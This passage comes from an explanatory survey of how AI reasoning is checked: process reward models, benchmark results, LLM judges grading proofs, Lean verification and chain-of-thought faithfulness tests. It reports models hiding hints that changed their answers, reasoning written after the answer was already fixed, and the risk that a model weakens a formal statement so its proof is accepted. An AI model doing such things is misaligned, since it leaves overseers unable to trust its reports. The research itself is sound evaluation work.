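F1 = 2 × a × b ÷ (a + b)

Here a is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions it accepts. On the hardest problems, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 90.5% of the sound solutions but located only 28.2% of the errors, which gives an F1 of 43.0. A checker that accepts everything scores 0, which it would not under the ordinary F1. A checker also gets no credit for rejecting a flawed solution at the wrong step. The headline score is the average F1 over four sets of problems.

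Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ProcessBench, used this test to compare the sources of labels. They also ran the older best-of-8 test, in which a model writes eight solutions, the process reward model picks one, and only the final answer counts.

| Training labels | Examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
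| Sampling, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge model, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human marking, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels gave by far the best results at finding errors, with the fewest examples. But the human-labelled dataset, PRM800K, uses different problems and solutions from the other two, so the labels may not explain the whole lead. The comparison between sampling and the judge model is cleaner because both labelled the same solutions.

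Best-of-8 ranks the four models in almost the opposite order, although the differences are small and a simple majority vote among the eight answers scores 66.2, higher than all four. Zhang and colleagues say the order reverses because best-of-8 gives full credit for a right answer with flawed steps, so a checker that rejects such solutions can lose points. Among ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the model trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in only 4%, compared with 38% for the model trained on PRM800K.

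They also found that four published process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these models had partly become answer checkers. This also helps explain why no single rule for combining step scores is best. A score learned from sampling estimates the chance of eventual success, and by the last step it reflects the whole solution. Multiplying such scores counts the same doubt several times. In their tests, using only the last step's score worked best with sampled labels, while multiplying the scores or taking the lowest one worked better with labels from people or judge models.

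Their remedy is a consensus filter, which keeps a solution in the training data only if the sampling method and a judge model place the first error at the same step. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 examples, and a model trained on these matched one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. Their final models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench. Even the smaller one beat the 72-billion-parameter judge that had helped label its data, which scored 61.2. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) again found that a model trained on unreliable automatic labels scored very low on ProcessBench, and that Alibaba's Qwen model, trained on a large set of step labels, did best overall.

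### Planted errors and the latest scores

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses planted errors rather than natural ones. GPT-4o rewrote correct PRM800K solutions to include a particular fault, such as a contradiction, a missing condition or a circular argument. The dataset has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and approved over 92% of the changes, so a small share of the labels is probably wrong.

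The score is a weighted sum of the F1 for sound steps and the F1 for faulty ones, and random guessing gets 50. In early 2025, the best model score was 68.8. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 reached it on the full set, and o1-mini reached it on a sample of 394 items. People scored 83.8. The models' main weakness was accepting faulty steps. Gemini recognised 89% of sound steps but only 50% of faulty ones, and a specialised model called ReasonEval-7B recognised 96% of sound steps but only 21% of faulty ones.

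Part of the gap arises because the test counts redundant steps, which are true but unnecessary, as faults. Training a model only on correctness does little to teach it to reject them. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter model scored 50.4 on redundancy, which is no better than guessing, and 73.7 on plainly false statements.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that had reached 74.6 on PRMBench by November 2026, still nine points below people. The paper's comparison includes no judge model from after early 2025, so it doesn't show how close current judge models come to human performance. On ProcessBench, GPRM scored 75.8, slightly below the 78.3 that the Qwen team's larger model had reached in January 2025.

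Judge models do better on ProcessBench, but their progress is also hard to see. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 84.4 for Gemini-3.8-flash and 80.1 for GPT-5.5 when the models reasoned before answering, both below the 87.9 that OpenAI's o1-mini scored in the original tests. The strongest current models are missing from these comparisons and the prompts differ, so the scores don't show that judge models have become worse at mathematics.

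Different standards of rigour may also lower scores. *LeanPRM* (October 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter checker on step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. It reports that this checker beat one trained on PRM800K by 4.1 points on PRMBench but lost to it by 8.1 points on ProcessBench. The ProcessBench annotators counted a missing justification as an error only when it affected the solution's validity, whereas the Lean-based labels are stricter. A stricter checker can therefore lose points for flagging steps that another mathematician might also object to.

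### Science, logic and agents

Sun and colleagues built LSR-Ben, also known as GR-Ben, to test whether step checking works outside mathematics. It has 3,595 solutions to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning, and it uses the same task and F1 score as ProcessBench. Annotators with a bachelor's degree marked the solutions, and each science problem went to someone with a degree in that subject. The judge models in the table answer without reasoning first.

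| Checker | Type | Mathematics (ProcessBench) | Science and logic (LSR-Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | Judge model | 83.4 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Judge model | 79.8 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Judge model | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM | Process reward model, trained on several fields | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 77.8 | 28.7 |

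All the checkers score lower outside mathematics, and the specialised ones lose the most. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B beats GPT-5.5 on mathematics but trails it by 13 points elsewhere. On abductive problems, which ask for the cause that best explains an observation, the Qwen model accepted 83% of the sound solutions but located only 4.5% of the errors. VersaPRM is far weaker at mathematics but holds up better in other fields, so narrow training data probably explains much of the drop. The two benchmarks used different problems and annotators, so the size of the drop is only approximate.

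In flawed solutions, the four best process reward models accepted the first error as correct 53% of the time, compared with 27% for the four best judge models. For errors of outside knowledge, such as a false fact in biology, the rates were 67% for the process reward models and 29% for the judge models. Judge models more often made the opposite mistake of flagging an earlier step that the annotators had accepted. GPT-5.5 did this in 42% of flawed solutions.

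Sun and colleagues count every early objection as a mistake by the model. Some of these objections may point to real errors that the annotators missed, as Seo and colleagues found with human labels on source support. Nobody has published a similar review for LSR-Ben.

Agents need a different definition of a wrong step, because a web search that finds nothing useful isn't an error, and some actions, such as emailing the wrong person, can't be undone. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three labels: +1 for a step that helps, 0 for a neutral or exploratory one, and −1 for a harmful or incorrect one. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error. Two annotators labelled each of 1,000 traces (8,509 steps in all) and agreed on 89.1% of the labels (a kappa of 0.77).

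The best of 20 judge models, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, chose the right label for 81.6% of steps. In 65.8% of traces, it correctly located the first error or correctly reported that there was none. Fan and colleagues analysed two models' mistakes in detail. Both models marked too many steps as helpful and had the most trouble with neutral steps. Often a neutral step can't be distinguished from a helpful one until later, when it becomes clear whether the agent uses what it found.

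The annotators saw labels from three language models before choosing their own, which might have made the models look better than they are. A separate group relabelled 100 traces without this help and matched the original labels on 84% of steps, so any such effect was probably modest.

The step labels did help to choose among agents' attempts. Fan and colleagues took eight attempts at each research question and had a judge model pick one, either by predicted success alone or by predicted success and then step labels. With DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoning as the judge, adding the step labels raised the share of correct picks from 56.6% to 64.2%. These percentages fit a test of 53 questions, which would make this a gain of four questions. The other four judges gained between one and eight questions.

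### Right answers from flawed derivations

Step checking matters most when the final answer is right, because an answer key can't reveal a flaw in the reasoning. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the solutions that correctly answered school problems contained a wrong step, and the share rose to 51.8% on the hardest olympiad set. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so current models may have lower rates. Still, the trend suggests that a right answer doesn't prove the reasoning was sound, especially on hard problems.

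Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in university-level mathematics, science and engineering in *PRIME*. Experts found that 17% of a first sample of model-written responses had a right answer but a flawed derivation. For example, a model might calculate the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and get 4π, which happens to be the correct area.

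The February 2026 benchmark has 2,530 responses, and 18 experts judged both the final answer and the derivation. A checker has to judge both too, and the table shows how often its verdicts matched the experts'.

| Checker | Final answer | Answer and derivation together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 91.5% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 90.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 91.8% | 86.0% |
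| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% | 77.0% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.7% | 73.3% |

The five are nearly equal at checking final answers and differ noticeably only when the derivation counts. CompassVerifier, built to compare final answers, does about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on that task but is the worst of the five at the harder task of grading derivations.

The models do worse than these accuracies suggest on responses that have a right answer but a flawed derivation. Wang and colleagues report results on such responses for only eight open models. CompassVerifier gave the right verdict on 5% of them and GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the eight, on 46%. The benchmark is especially hard for GPT-OSS-120B because the researchers kept only responses on which that model gave inconsistent verdicts in eight trials. It wrongly accepted 54% of the flawed derivations here, but would probably accept a smaller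 share of ordinary ones.

### Writing a critique before the verdict

A standard process reward model reads a trace and returns only numbers. Newer ones, such as the model described in *R-PRM* (2025), first write out an analysis of each step. GenPRM (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also writes a short program to test the step, runs it, and takes the output into account. Running code would expose the bad subtraction in the lighthouse trace, but it would reveal a wrong formula only if the model wrote a program that tested the choice of formula.

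The next table compares three models of the same size on ProcessBench, using F1 scores from Zhang and colleagues and from the GPRM paper.

| Model | School problems | Competition | Olympiad | Hardest olympiad set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scores only | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| R-PRM-7B, written analysis | 80.7 | 76.9 | 63.8 | 60.1 | 70.4 |
| GenPRM-7B, analysis and code | 73.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |

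The averages are close, so writing a critique doesn't guarantee better grading. GenPRM loses nine points on the easiest problems but gains seven or eight on the hardest, where people most need help. However, the three models had different training data, so we can't tell from the table how much of GenPRM's advantage comes from running code.

Judge models allow a cleaner comparison, because developers can switch a model's reasoning on and off. Sun and colleagues did this for seven models, including these four:

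| Model | ProcessBench, reasoning off → on | LSR-Ben, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 → 73.6 | 29.3 → 32.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 → 76.5 | 36.7 → 45.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 → 80.1 | 50.1 → 58.9 |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4 → 84.4 | 63.8 → 64.4 |

Reasoning before answering raised all four models' averages, by between less than a point and nearly twenty. The smallest model gained the most on mathematics but little elsewhere, and its F1 on abductive problems fell from 19.0 to 5.8. Results for agents are also mixed. In Fan and colleagues' test, reasoning raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy at locating the first error from 55.0% to 65.8%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 58.3% to 57.5%.

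Besides the question and the earlier steps, GPRM reads the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. It then writes whether the current step fits what came before, whether later steps make good use of it, whether it is correct in itself, and whether it still helps answer the question. Reading the later steps helps because models sometimes try an idea, find that it fails and go back, and a checker that stops reading at the failed idea may call it the first error. In the GPRM paper's own analysis, showing the model the later steps cut the share of cases in which it misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%.

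The method is well suited to finished solutions. It is less practical for steering a model that is still writing, because the model would have to continue from each candidate step to a full solution before GPRM could score that step.

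## Grading whole proofs

Proof problems often have no final answer to compare with an answer key, so a judge model has to assess whether the written argument establishes the theorem. Step scores alone are not enough for this, because every line of a proof can be true while the proof leaves out a case or establishes a weaker result than the one required.

### How one gap can void a proof

An old trick argument, adapted here to lighthouses, "proves" that all lighthouses are the same height. One lighthouse is as tall as itself. Suppose that any n lighthouses are the same height, and take n + 1 of them. Without the last one, the other n are the same height by assumption. Without the first one, the other n are also the same height. The two groups overlap, so all n + 1 lighthouses are the same height. Repeating this step extends the result to any number of lighthouses.

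The inductive step fails only when n is 1. With two lighthouses, each group contains just one, so the groups don't overlap. The step is valid for every larger n, but those cases depend on the first one. Readers can tell that something is wrong here because the conclusion is absurd. A proof of a plausible theorem could contain the same gap without that clue.

A checker that gave credit for each sound sentence would score this argument highly, but a mathematician would give it almost no credit. Olympiad markers grade proofs from 0 to 7, and Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, reduce this scale to four main grades: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly incorrect one with some relevant results, and 0 for the rest. A judge that mistakes a fatal gap for a minor error would therefore give a 6 instead of a 1, which is five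 points too high.

### What the judge reads

A judge model always gets the problem and the candidate proof. It may also get a reference solution and a marking scheme that divides the seven points among the parts of the proof. For one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, about the digits of a large power, the scheme gives one point for a formula that describes each digit. The judge can look for that formula and check it against the reference solution before grading the next part.

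Without these materials, the judge has to work out what a proof would need, which can be as hard as solving the problem. This is usually the case in research, because a new theorem has no reference solution.

A reference solution can also mislead a judge when the candidate proof uses a different method. Luong and colleagues built a judge called ProofAutoGrader by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. They found that it sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct but unconventional proofs.

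### Average grades and single grades

In the main results, from November 2025, ProofAutoGrader's average grades correlated strongly with those of human experts. Both graded proofs by 14 public models, and Luong and colleagues compared the average grades each model received. The correlation was 0.96 on 30 easier problems and 0.93 on 30 harder ones, where 1 would mean that the two sets of averages lie exactly on a straight line. The correlation was 0.87 on 170 of Google's internal systems.

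These figures show that the judge can rank models, but they reveal little about how well it grades a single proof. In this invented example, three models each write four proofs, and a grade of 6 or 7 counts as a pass:

| Model | Human grades | Judge's grades | Human average | Judge's average | Same pass/fail verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 7, 1 | 1, 6, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| B | 7, 0, 6, 3 | 1, 6, 7, 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 of 4 |
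| C | 7, 7, 3, 7 | 6, 7, 7, 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 of 4 |

The averages match perfectly, so their correlation is 1. But the judge gives the right pass/fail verdict on only 6 of the 12 proofs. Since both sides pass half of the proofs, that much agreement is expected by chance, so kappa is 0.

Real judges do better than this, but averaging hides their mistakes in the same way. Suppose a judge's grades are typically off by 2.5 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are independent, the average over 30 problems will typically be off by only 2.5 ÷ √30, or about 0.5 points. The 14 models' human averages on the harder problems ran from 0.2 to 4.6 points, so an error of that size would barely change the correlation. Giving every model two extra points wouldn't change it at all.

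Luong and colleagues also tested judges on single proofs, asking models to sort 1,000 proofs into four categories without a reference solution or guidelines. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 54% correct, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The researchers attribute the contrast with ProofAutoGrader to both the averaging and the missing solution and guidelines.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) helps to separate these two causes. The researchers took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA olympiad and planted errors that should lower the score by a particular number of points. The most common errors were logical gaps and misapplied theorems. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 solutions, and the researchers measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa.

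The experts' kappa was 0.76. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Every model in the main comparison scored below 0.70, even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. The next table shows some of the models, with each figure averaged over repeated attempts.

| Judge model | Kappa with reference and scheme | Kappa without | Average error with reference and scheme (points) |
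|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, better of two settings | 0.51 | 0.50 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.47 | 0.37 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | +1.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | +1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 | +3.1 |

Most of these judges graded too generously, GPT-4o by three points out of seven. Even with all the materials, they agreed with the experts on single proofs much less than ProofAutoGrader's correlations might suggest. Averaging probably explains a good part of the difference. The materials helped most of the stronger models but not Qwen3.5-27B or Kimi K2.5. Ospanov and colleagues examined some smaller models that the materials also didn't help, and found that these models often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up.

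The test used only 48 solutions to six problems, so the gap between the experts and the best models with the marking scheme could be partly due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the larger gap when the models had no marking scheme. The planted errors may also be harder to spot than natural ones, since the rest of each proof closely follows a correct solution.

Asking a model 16 times and taking the most common grade improved agreement by only about 5% on average. A more elaborate method has the model generate an argument for each grade from 0 to 7 and then rate the arguments, with more attempts for the promising grades. This raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's kappa from 0.46 to 0.63, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stayed unchanged at 0.66. The method also requires a reference solution, so it wouldn't help with a new theorem.

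Human experts don't always agree closely either. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), kappa between pairs of human graders ranged from 0.48 to 0.83 on 11 graduate-level graph theory problems. The automated judge and the humans disagreed most about proofs that were wordy or nearly complete.

### University proofs and generous judges

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies to use PhD-level graders. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Forty-eight expert graders spent over 1,000 hours scoring the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. Seven judge models then scored the same proofs.

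The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table compares three of the judges with the experts. The rejection rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from the other published figures.

| Judge model | Proofs passed | Bad proofs accepted | Good proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

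Gonzalez and colleagues correctly describe DeepSeek-V3 as the judge closest to the human pass rate, but that measure makes it look more accurate than it is. Out of every 100 proofs, it wrongly accepts about 13 and wrongly rejects about 8, and these mistakes largely cancel in the pass rate. GPT-5.2 Pro has a pass rate further from the experts' but makes fewer mistakes, about 18 per 100 proofs instead of 21.

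The size and direction of the bias depend on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored them about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues think the low scores arise because experts let proofs skip routine steps in standard calculations, while the models deduct points for it.

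Some of the bad proofs had gaps much like the one in the lighthouse argument. In a problem about arbitrary graphs, which may be infinite, models assumed the graph was finite so that their induction would end. The experts took off at least half the marks for such faults.

More detailed instructions made little difference to how closely GPT-5.2 Pro's grades matched the experts'. The model graded the proofs once by a general standard of correctness and once by a stricter course rubric, which penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the general standard and 0.67 under the course rubric. The experts had used only the general standard, so the correlation should have fallen further if the model had really followed the stricter rubric.

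QEDBench's judges include some old models, and its strongest date from late 2025. Ospanov and colleagues tested some newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4, and found that they were still too generous in most cases. None of these studies included a judge from the second half of 2026, so they don't show how well the best current models grade proofs.

### Cheap judges and voting rules

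Results are more encouraging when the judge has a reference solution and only has to pass or fail the proof. Grayzel's *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (August 2026) tested this on the 1,000 graded proofs that Luong and colleagues had published. The judges had no problem-specific marking scheme.

On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same pass/fail verdict as the human grader 87.5% of the time in the best of four runs, and 85.1% on average. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the grader 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. Marking every proof as a fail would have scored 71.5%. GPT-OSS-120B therefore did about as well as the two expensive models, for a hundredth of what Claude Opus 4.7 cost.

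This fits the planted-error study, where the inexpensive DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with experts more closely than GPT-5 did. The expensive models were still slightly better at ranking proofs by quality. Cheap judges may also depend more on the reference solution. Grayzel cites a study by Naik and colleagues in which, without a reference solution, cheap judges trailed the leading models by about 10% in accuracy.

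Grayzel then ran three cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs and combined their verdicts by two rules. Majority voting passes a proof if at least two judges accept it, while the unanimous rule requires all three. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge or rule | Bad proofs accepted (of 659) | Good proofs rejected (of 341) | Share of passes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
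| Gemma-4-31B | 183 (28%) | 16 (5%) | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 (18%) | 38 (11%) | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 (10%) | 64 (19%) | 19% |
| Majority of the three | 107 (16%) | 30 (9%) | 26% |
| All three | 45 (7%) | 76 (22%) | 15% |

Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority cuts the number of bad proofs accepted by more than half, but more than doubles the number of good proofs rejected. Unanimity suits a developer who wants to avoid training a model on false proofs and can do without some sound ones. Majority voting suits someone who will read the accepted proofs anyway and doesn't want to miss any sound ones.

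The three judges make many of the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, all three would wrongly accept the same proof for only about 3 of the 659 bad proofs (0.28 × 0.18 × 0.10 × 659), but they did so for 45. Borderline proofs account for much of the difference. Human graders had given 32 of the 45 a 4 or 5, but the judges could only answer 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to give a nearly correct proof either a passing score or almost no credit. Only the other 13 were clearly poor.

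The trade-off between the two rules appeared again on ProofBench, a separate set of 435 graded proofs, but the ranking of the judges changed. By kappa, Gemma-4-31B went from the worst of the three to the best, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from best to worst because it rejected 39% of the good proofs. Error rates change even more between tasks. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 11% of sound proofs in this test but 47% of supported claims in the earlier citation test by Leung and colleagues.

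### A judge stricter than teaching assistants

AI judges don't always grade too generously. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, had OpenAI's o3-mini grade 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question from a university course. They gave the model the instructor's solution and the grading rubric. A graduate and an undergraduate teaching assistant also graded each answer.

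The two assistants gave the same rubric grade for solution quality 87% of the time. The model agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. On the last part, which built on the earlier ones, the assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time and with the model 33%.

The model often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistants did. It also took marks off for omitting steps that the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes for approaches that differed from the instructor's. These are mostly disagreements about standards, and a rubric can't settle them unless it includes the course's conventions.

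The study covers one question in one course, and o3-mini was already an old model when the paper appeared in February 2026. The strictness may also come from grading students' work, where a grader can object to the rough presentation of a sound proof, whereas a model's proof may be well written but flawed.

The same strictness was more useful for comments than for grades. Mahinpei and colleagues asked 13 other teaching assistants to rank anonymous feedback on the students' work. In the 81 cases where all the options were available, they ranked the model's comments first 28 times, the graduate assistants' 25 times and the undergraduates' 15 times, and preferred to write their own 13 times. They liked the model's detail when a proof had major errors, but found its comments too wordy when the proof was largely correct.

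### Checking proofs in Lean

A formal proof removes the need to grade the argument. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. Its library, Mathlib, contains a large amount of mathematics that Lean has already checked, so a new proof can build on existing theorems.

Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that each step follows by fixed logical rules from the definitions, the axioms and what came before. Fluent prose can't affect the result, and the kernel can't fill a gap by guessing what the author meant. The lighthouse argument would fail because it needs a lighthouse that belongs to both groups, and with two lighthouses there isn't one.

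If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in the code. Someone still has to check that this statement expresses the intended theorem. For example, Lean's ordinary subtraction for natural numbers returns 0 when the true result is negative, so 1891 − 1956 is 0. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that one quantity is always at least as large as another, and writes this as "the first minus the second is never negative". That statement is true of any two natural numbers, so Lean would accept a short, valid proof of it even if the first quantity were smaller.

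A reader therefore has to check the statement and every definition it uses, and make sure the code doesn't add its own axioms or contain placeholders for missing proofs. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, but only a person who understands the subject can judge whether a definition means what it should. These checks usually take much less work than checking the whole proof, because the statement may take a few lines and the proof thousands.

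The kernel can also have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a soundness bug, a fault that could let Lean accept a proof of something false. Checking the code with a separately written kernel guards against this, since two programs are unlikely to share the same bug. Xena's overall view is that Lean code is important evidence for a theorem, but AI-written code needs some tests first.

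On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Lean's formal checking would have rejected an argument that relied on the wrong sign. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but according to Xena none of the withdrawn three did.

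*OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) notes that OpenAI had warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors. Three withdrawals in a day from roughly 400 such manuscripts don't give an error rate for the rest, because nobody could have read them all in that time.

The manuscripts with Lean code raise the other problem, which is what the code actually states. According to a passage from the Xena post, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 theorems have Lean code, but for an estimated 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean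 code" could easily assume that it did.

By mid-November, nobody had systematically run Xena's recommended tests on the whole release. These tests are especially important for code written by a model that has learned to get proofs accepted, because it could do so by weakening the statement being proved.

A newer example separates the checked part from the rest more clearly. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers claiming to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A counterexample would be a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that, according to a public build report, Lean accepted a proof of one such counterexample, which is enough for a disproof. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many. The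 accepted theorem doesn't cover that claim, so a reader has to judge it from the written argument.

Formal checking is also becoming easier to use. Taylor provides instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify a paper in Lean. Authors are well placed to check that the formal statement matches their theorem, since they know what they meant. But Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (*How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, 2026) warn against rushing to formalise the whole subject with AI. They welcome the project if people do it well, but expect a careless version would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources. A wrong definition in a shared library could do such damage, because Lean would keep accepting valid proofs about the wrong thing.

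## Testing whether the answer depended on the written reasoning

A valid proof establishes its theorem no matter how its author found it, so someone who needs only the theorem doesn't have to check whether the model used its written reasoning. That check matters when a reader takes a good grade as a reason to trust the model on other problems. For example, a model might write out a correct subtraction showing that the lighthouse at Velm served for 65 years, but get the answer from its training data without using the subtraction. If a step checker passes that reasoning, the pass is no evidence that the model can work out the figure for a lighthouse that wasn't in its training data.

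Even when the answer is right, flawed steps can also matter for other questions. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) collected correct answers from two small models whose traces contained statements that the supplied news article didn't support. GPT-5.2 then wrote new questions based on those statements, and the models failed 59% and 49% of them. These rates overstate the ordinary risk because the researchers kept the hardest of five candidate questions each time. They also didn't test questions based on sound steps for comparison.

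Most tests of whether an answer depended on the written reasoning date from 2023. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and paraphrased the written reasoning of Claude models, and found that the effect on the answers varied greatly between tasks. Turpin and colleagues put hints in prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured, and models followed the hints without mentioning them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the hint test on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

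### Cutting the trace short

In a truncation test, the tester cuts off the reasoning trace partway, adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the model's answer. If it differs from the answer the model gave after the full trace, something in the missing text affected the answer, though not necessarily the stated logic. If the two match, the rest of the trace didn't change the answer the model had already reached.

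An early answer may simply mean that the question was easy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two benchmarks. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions need only recall, both models could usually give their final answer at the very start of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, their accuracy began close to chance and improved as the trace went on.

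Boppana and colleagues also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, report whether each partial trace had reached an answer. They compared how fast the forced answers and Gemini's reports improved. A gap of 0 means that both improved at the same rate, as you would expect if the tested model were working out its answer in the written trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.51 on the recall questions and 0.01 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.33 and 0.19, a much weaker contrast.

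To rule out easy questions, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, dropped every question the model could answer correctly without a trace, and every trace that raised its confidence by less than 0.5. In the remaining traces, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. Gemma 4 26B often reached that sentence after 13% to 23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports a similar pattern on hard benchmarks, where on average 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the last change of answer.

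Scalena and colleagues call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer. But some of it may be real checking that found no mistakes, just as a proofreader can read a page carefully and change nothing. To find out whether the checks work, a tester has to introduce an error and see whether the later text corrects it.

### Inserting an error

In the lighthouse example, a tester changes the closing date in the trace to see whether the answer changes too. If the answer follows the error, the model was using that part of the trace. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the date, or it may have corrected the error, as it should.

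Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump in confidence, the answer stayed the same in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the model had only the altered opening in the first condition and still had the intact opening in the second. The later text sometimes matters too, since altering it changed up to 28% of the answers.

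Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, ran a larger test on twelve open models. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the model's own reasoning and let it continue. A response counted as faithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's original reasoning and answer agreed with each other.
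- After the insertion, its reasoning and answer still formed a coherent chain, and any change of position pointed out the flaw that justified it.
- The insertion changed the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

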